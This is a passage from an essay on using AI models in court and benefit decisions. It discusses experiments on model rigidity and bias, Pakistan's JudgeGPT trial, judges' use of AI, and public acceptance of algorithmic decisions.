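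Those numbers are high, but they should be discounted somewhat. The cases had public recordings, so the models may have seen reports of them in training, although the researchers changed the participants' names. The test was also easier than matching the court, because the models only had to come closer to the court's judgment than to two deliberately bad ones. And the models received an organised file, with the evidence described and the relevant statutes attached, which somebody has to prepare in a real case.

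The commercial models' errors mostly came from applying the statute too rigidly. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same tendency in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared three models with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat more flexible.

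Katz and Zamir tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all since been replaced, and nothing suggests that language models will always be rigid. Rigidity also isn't always a fault. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, who ran the war crimes experiment with Saran, described another experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. But Posner noted that law students are rigid too, and asked whether we would want them as judges.

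Consistency becomes a problem where the law deliberately leaves a question open. Courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably, a standard meant to reflect the community's views. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 such questions to people and to models. The models' typical answers often fell within the range of the human ones, but the models' answers varied much less than people's. If every court used the same model, one view of what is reasonable would prevail everywhere, and no judge would be left to dissent. Crootof (2019) warned in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that bringing AI into judging could freeze the law in this way.

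The models are not free of bias either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* reports that the models it tested were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which prestige sways judgment, but more prone to the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have suffered a wrong.

So the CDEI's view depended partly on the limits of its time. Automated judgement is no longer hard to imagine for decisions made on paper, such as many benefit claims. Policing and child protection differ because much of the evidence doesn't exist until a person goes to get it. A social worker notices that a child flinches when a stepfather comes in, and a model can use that observation only if she writes it down. She is therefore indispensable as a witness, but this doesn't show that she should also make the decision. What she chooses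 to write will still influence whoever does.

Making models more accurate also doesn't settle who should have the authority to decide. When two outcomes are equally defensible in law, greater accuracy doesn't help choose between them, and someone still has to choose. Posner wants a human to decide close calls "so we can argue about it". Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its answer, though the CDEI had a similar doubt about people's reasons. The difference is that people can remove a judge from office or elect a different government, and the judge has to live among those who disagree.

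### What happens when judges use the models

The line between human and machine decisions is already less clear than a right to a human decision implies. The University of Chicago article cites surveys in which a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. The evidence is thin, since Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) is based on 112 replies from a sample of 502 judges, and judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply. Posner expects judges to rely on AI increasingly without always disclosing it, so a defendant who won the right to a human decision could receive one drafted by a model.

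Pakistan has openly tried giving judges an AI assistant. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who had it but took only the general course, mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts.

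Courts where more judges had the tool and the training resolved more cases. At the typical level of exposure, the gain was 6.3%, or about 1,848 extra cases a year in a district. Appeals fell slightly, and the judgments were no worse written. Few appeals don't prove that the rulings were right, since many people can't afford to appeal. But the trial weakens the argument that judges should be replaced because they are too slow, since they resolved more cases while still making the decisions themselves. Speed matters because a right to a human decision is worth less if the decision takes years. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, against 30 in England and Wales, and its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024.

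### What the public will accept

People may want a human decision even when they know an algorithm would do better. A participant in one study that Huq cites felt that using an algorithm to make an important decision from past data was unfair in itself. A government that ignores this feeling risks losing the trust that makes people accept decisions that go against them.

CDEI surveys found modest opposition in Britain to algorithms that help with decisions about people. Before the 2020 exam controversy, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms in this way, and 19% of those who knew objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping. By October, awareness had risen to 62% and opposition to 23%. Those are small changes for such a widely reported scandal. But respondents had to assume that the algorithm was fair and accurate and that it only helped with decisions,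 so the results can't show how many people would accept an algorithm that decided alone, or one whose accuracy they had to take on trust.

Those answers also date from before most people had used a chatbot. The Regulatory Review suggests that the preference for human decisions may fade, and that people may come to demand decisions by AI. They might, particularly in offices where a human decision means a long wait and a two-minute review. The CDEI's board allowed for this when it wrote that justice may require processes in which human judgement "can intervene where needed". A process in which the algorithm decides most claims and Ruth phones everyone it refuses would meet that description, unlike the present one, in which she clicks through 200 claims a day.
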